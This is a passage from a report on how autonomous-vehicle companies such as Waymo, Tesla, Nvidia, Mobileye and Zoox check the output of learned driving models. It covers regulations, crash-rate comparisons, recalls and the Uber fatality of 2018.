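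Pek and colleagues called certification the main obstacle to selling their method, and hoped that regulators would adopt legal safety as a standard. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping on motorways, takes a narrower approach. In its original form, it requires the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, provided that the time to collision is greater than

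$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. This is the time the car needs if it reacts within 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The requirement also assumes that the other vehicle was visible as it moved across and keeps its speed afterwards.

For a vehicle that cuts in 10 m/s slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, RSS with the settings from the running example requires 81.4 m. The regulation's limit is based only on whether the car can avoid this particular collision, while RSS also allows for the other driver braking to a stop.

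## What companies have deployed and what their records show

UN Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid certain collisions but leaves the design to the manufacturer. Companies have divided the work between learned driving models and safety checks in different ways. Waymo combines a learned planner with a check on the planner's output. Its robotaxis had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026.

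### Waymo's validation layer

Two components of Waymo's driving model interpret the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. The other is a vision-language model for rare situations in which a clear path may be the wrong one. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle, where the car should turn around or take another route even if the lanes around the vehicle are empty. A decoder uses the output of both components to generate trajectories. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour.

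The model's components exchange long lists of learned numbers that people cannot easily interpret. The model also outputs an explicit description of the scene, including objects and road features. An output check needs such a description, but a purely end-to-end system, which turns sensor data directly into steering commands, doesn't have to produce one.

Waymo's validation layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo writes in its August 2026 post that the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer is therefore more than a set of hand-written rules. This weakens one of the main arguments for an output check, because an auditor can read a test that compares a gap with 62.6 m but not a network's judgement about who has right of way. A learned check may still be better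 for laws that nobody has managed to turn into short formulas.

Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but it wrote in December 2025 that the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relied only on those signals, it could not check for a pedestrian missing from the model's description. In its posts, Waymo doesn't say how heavily the layer relies on these signals, how often it rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection. Vitelli and colleagues did report how much of the time SafetyNet's fallback layer was in control.

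Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended the design in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said Waymo had found that purely end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar" at the scale of its service. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with a long head start in testing and driving data, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. Waymo is in a good position to have made the comparison, but it gives no crash rates or test results for the end-to-end systems it rejected.

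### Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz, Mobileye and Zoox

Nvidia sells computers and driving software to carmakers. Its diagram of Halos, its safety system, shows an end-to-end model alongside a conventional stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails check the end-to-end plan, and the car follows either that plan or a fallback, which appears to come from the conventional stack. The diagram also has a label for anomalies and uncertainty, so the car may switch to the fallback when the model is unsure as well as when its plan fails a check.

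NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing of Alpamayo, the company's AI driving model, with independent safety checks. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on automated driving, gave a reason for the extra layers when he told the company's blog that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers traditionally verify each part of a system and then reason about how the parts fit together, which they cannot do with a single network.

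Mercedes-Benz uses Nvidia's software in its CLA saloon. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, and a conventional stack runs in parallel as a safeguard. The driver must also keep watching the road, which adds a human check. A complete second stack can do more than brake when a plan fails, but engineers have to build and maintain two planners.

Mobileye uses RSS to limit what its planning software may do, and has a separate method for combining systems that might be wrong. A primary system gives an answer, such as where the lane runs. A guardian judges whether the answer is right, and a fallback supplies another if the guardian rejects it. The final answer can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently in one decision in 1,000, the chance of a wrong answer is about

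$$3\times\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^2=3\ \text{in a million}.$$

As with redundant sensors, a shared cause of failure, such as glare, would make wrong answers more common than this.

Zoox runs a collision avoidance system alongside its main driving software. The system separately looks for obstacles in the car's path and can make the car brake. It may detect an obstacle that the main software missed, which a check that relies on the planner's own list of objects would also miss.

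### The case for end-to-end driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes under a driver's supervision. In *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, Tesla asks for exemptions from parts of UN Regulation 171, which governs such systems. Tesla argues that, by imitating good human driving, its network learns to keep safe distances, obey traffic rules and avoid collisions. The network chooses a trajectory through "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with deterministic rules. Tesla also argues that many of the regulation's limits prevent FSD from taking safe actions it has learned.

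One of the requested exemptions would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 European driving samples in which FSD exceeded the limit this way. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. An output check that enforced the speed limit would reject the car's plan in all of these cases. The study shows that FSD speeds about as much as other drivers do, but not that speeding makes the car safer.

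Another exemption concerns the regulation's threshold for sideways acceleration, which is about 3 m/s². Tyres on dry asphalt can supply about 8 m/s², so the threshold is a rule of conduct rather than a physical limit. Exceeding it might be justified when a car swerves around someone. Tesla reports that FSD exceeds the threshold 55 to 75 per cent less often than people driving Teslas with active safety features.

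Tesla's safety case for FSD rests on driver monitoring, system limits, warnings and driver education as well as the network's driving, and the company does not claim that the network is safe on its own. It writes that judging FSD only by how well it drives would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". The driver in effect checks the network's output by watching what it does and taking over if it looks dangerous. Tesla also counts how often automatic emergency braking activates while FSD is driving, which suggests that this function stays on as a further safeguard.

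Wayve, a British company, also trains a single network to drive from sensor data. Axios groups it with Tesla and Waabi as companies that describe their systems as capable of humanlike reasoning. Wayve argues that one model can learn from many cities and vehicle types, then drive in new places without the detailed maps that Waymo uses. If Wayve is right, expanding to a new city would take less work because engineers would not have to map it and write local rules first. That would be a commercial advantage, but Wayve would still need to show that the model is safe there.

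### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The figures below are crashes per million miles through March 2026, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
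| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.06 | 1.11 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same general approach to analyse 56.7 million miles of driving in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, because Waymo lacks detailed enough data on when people drive.

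Over 220.6 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a reduction of 94 per cent. This is strong evidence that the whole system is safer than human drivers on the streets where it operates. But the comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not show how safely the cars drive on freeways.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes in collisions between vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 340. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 73 injury crashes compared with an expected 139, and these collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A check on the car's own following distance cannot stop another driver from hitting it from behind. An overcautious check that brakes suddenly could make such crashes more likely, but Waymo's summary doesn't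 show which vehicle hit the other or why.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still favourable difference, with 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. There were 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall result varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where there were few miles to compare.

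The same study counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles and 50 involving Cruise vehicles. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for either company because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. These figures therefore do not support a comparison between Zoox's collision avoidance system and Waymo's validation layer.

### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla's European dossier compares FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. FSD covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. Depending on road type, its rate of major collisions was 40 to 69 per cent lower than these drivers' rate, and its rate of minor collisions was 48 to 59 per cent lower.

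This comparison has the advantage of keeping the make of car the same. However, drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla could not adjust for weather, traffic density, time of day or how difficult the driving was. If drivers tend to take over before a difficult junction, the manual figures include more of the risky driving. Tesla acknowledges that the results are associations and not estimates of FSD's effect.

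Tesla also reports no collisions due to FSD's performance in 793,000 miles of European testing by its engineers. For major collisions, this is weak evidence. According to figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), people driving Teslas without active safety features have one major collision about every 855,000 miles. At that rate, the chance of no major collisions in the test would be

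$$e^{-793/855}\approx 40\%.$$

The absence of minor collisions is more informative because they are several times as common. But the test drivers could intervene, and the count excludes any collisions that Tesla blamed on something else.

Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is harder to interpret. Tesla estimates the national crash rate from government figures for miles driven and for crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Those sources do not separate highways from other roads as Tesla does, so the company splits the national rate using the ratio it finds among its own manually driven cars. Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the critique of RSS's physical assumptions, objects to this comparison in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, arguing that the road categories do not match and that the drivers, vehicles and locations differ too.

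A Reuters investigation found that flawed methods inflated Tesla's safety figures by a factor of three, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* (2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) then published a letter asking NHTSA to address gaps in its data on automated vehicles.

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash about four times as often. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of a crash, because robotaxi companies have to report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would ignore. Fourteen crashes are also too few to calculate a precise rate.

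### The school-bus recall

A car can have a low crash rate and still break traffic laws. In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a conflict between two rules in Waymo's software, one to stop for school buses and one to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. The features that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles had caused no such problem until an August 2025 software release changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus it had stopped for, and moved the car out of the way.

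Both rules were sensible, but the software gave the wrong one priority. A strict ranking of rules, like RuleFuser's, might have kept the car stationary regardless of its predictor's output. The recall report doesn't specify whether the features were learned or hand-written, or mention the validation layer. If that layer was already testing trajectories against traffic law, it either had no adequate rule for this case or received the wrong information.

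The first known incident of a Waymo vehicle illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September. Waymo deployed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

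On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. NHTSA has not yet established what caused them.

At least one of the later incidents involved a human error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a bus picking up children in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. A safety check would have helped only if it could overrule the worker.

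### Other recalls and investigations

In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of these incidents, and Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US.

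The other recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. An officer's order to stop still applies when the car cannot see the officer, so a check that considers only what is visible at that moment could approve a plan to drive on. It could also approve a plan to enter an empty closed lane if the perception system misread the cones.

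While Waymo worked on its freeway software, it kept its cars off freeways with a simple rule outside the model. It took the same approach in an earlier recall, after cars slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps before it had a permanent remedy. Like Zoox's temporary restriction to slower roads, these rules withdraw the service from places or conditions that the software cannot yet handle.

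NHTSA is also investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, had minor injuries. Koschi's method addresses this danger by planning for an imaginary road user behind every obstruction, but it would also make a car drive slowly past many parked vehicles with nobody behind them.

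Tesla faces a broader inquiry into traffic violations, which covers about 2.9 million vehicles. When the inquiry opened in October 2025, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) listed 58 incidents with FSD engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of them, the car ran a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. By December, the total had reached 80, according to EVmagz. These counts don't show how often violations occur, because many probably go unreported.

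Rules against both behaviours would be easy to write, but an output check can enforce a red-light rule only if it has the right signal colour. Some drivers complained that FSD had detected the wrong colour, and a check that used the same reading would have approved those plans. A check would have been more useful where FSD recognised the red light and still drove into the junction, but the inquiry has not established how many such cases there were.

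NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, since some cars reportedly moved into an opposing lane with little notice. This matters for Tesla's design because a driver, who has to notice the mistake, decide to act and turn the wheel, is a much slower check than a program that tests the trajectory before the car follows it.

NHTSA is separately investigating how FSD responds to reduced visibility. The inquiry includes nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation. Rules about trajectories would do little to prevent such crashes if the cameras could not detect the hazard.

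### Why these records do not isolate the effect of a check

Comparing Waymo's low crash rate with the complaints about Tesla can't establish whether the validation layer is responsible, because the two systems differ in too many other ways. Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on eight cameras to see the road. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, but Tesla's customers can use FSD across whole countries. Tesla's system also has a human driver, who may prevent a crash or cause one by taking over badly, whereas Waymo's cars have no driver. The companies also count different types of crash.

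Waymo's record alone doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the company removed its validation layer and the rate of serious crashes doubled. Over another 220.6 million miles, we would expect about six serious crashes instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Running that experiment on public roads would also be hard to justify.

Simulation is a safer way to measure a safety check's effect, as in the tests of SafetyNet with and without its fallback layer. A robotaxi company could also record every trajectory its check rejects and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. The company could then count the collisions the check prevented and the needless stops it caused.

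### Uber's one-second delay

Logic placed after a model can also make a car less safe. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report describes what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

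The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency action, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. During that second, the system was supposed to check the danger or give the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking at a phone. The car was travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h) when the delay began and hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

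If the car had instead braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 18 mph (29 km/h), ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure. The impact would have had about a fifth of the energy of the actual one.

Even without the delay, the car would not have braked hard, because Uber had also programmed it to do so only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg and needed more than 26 m to stop.

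The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, a check independent of Uber's software, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the emergency braking switched on. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact.
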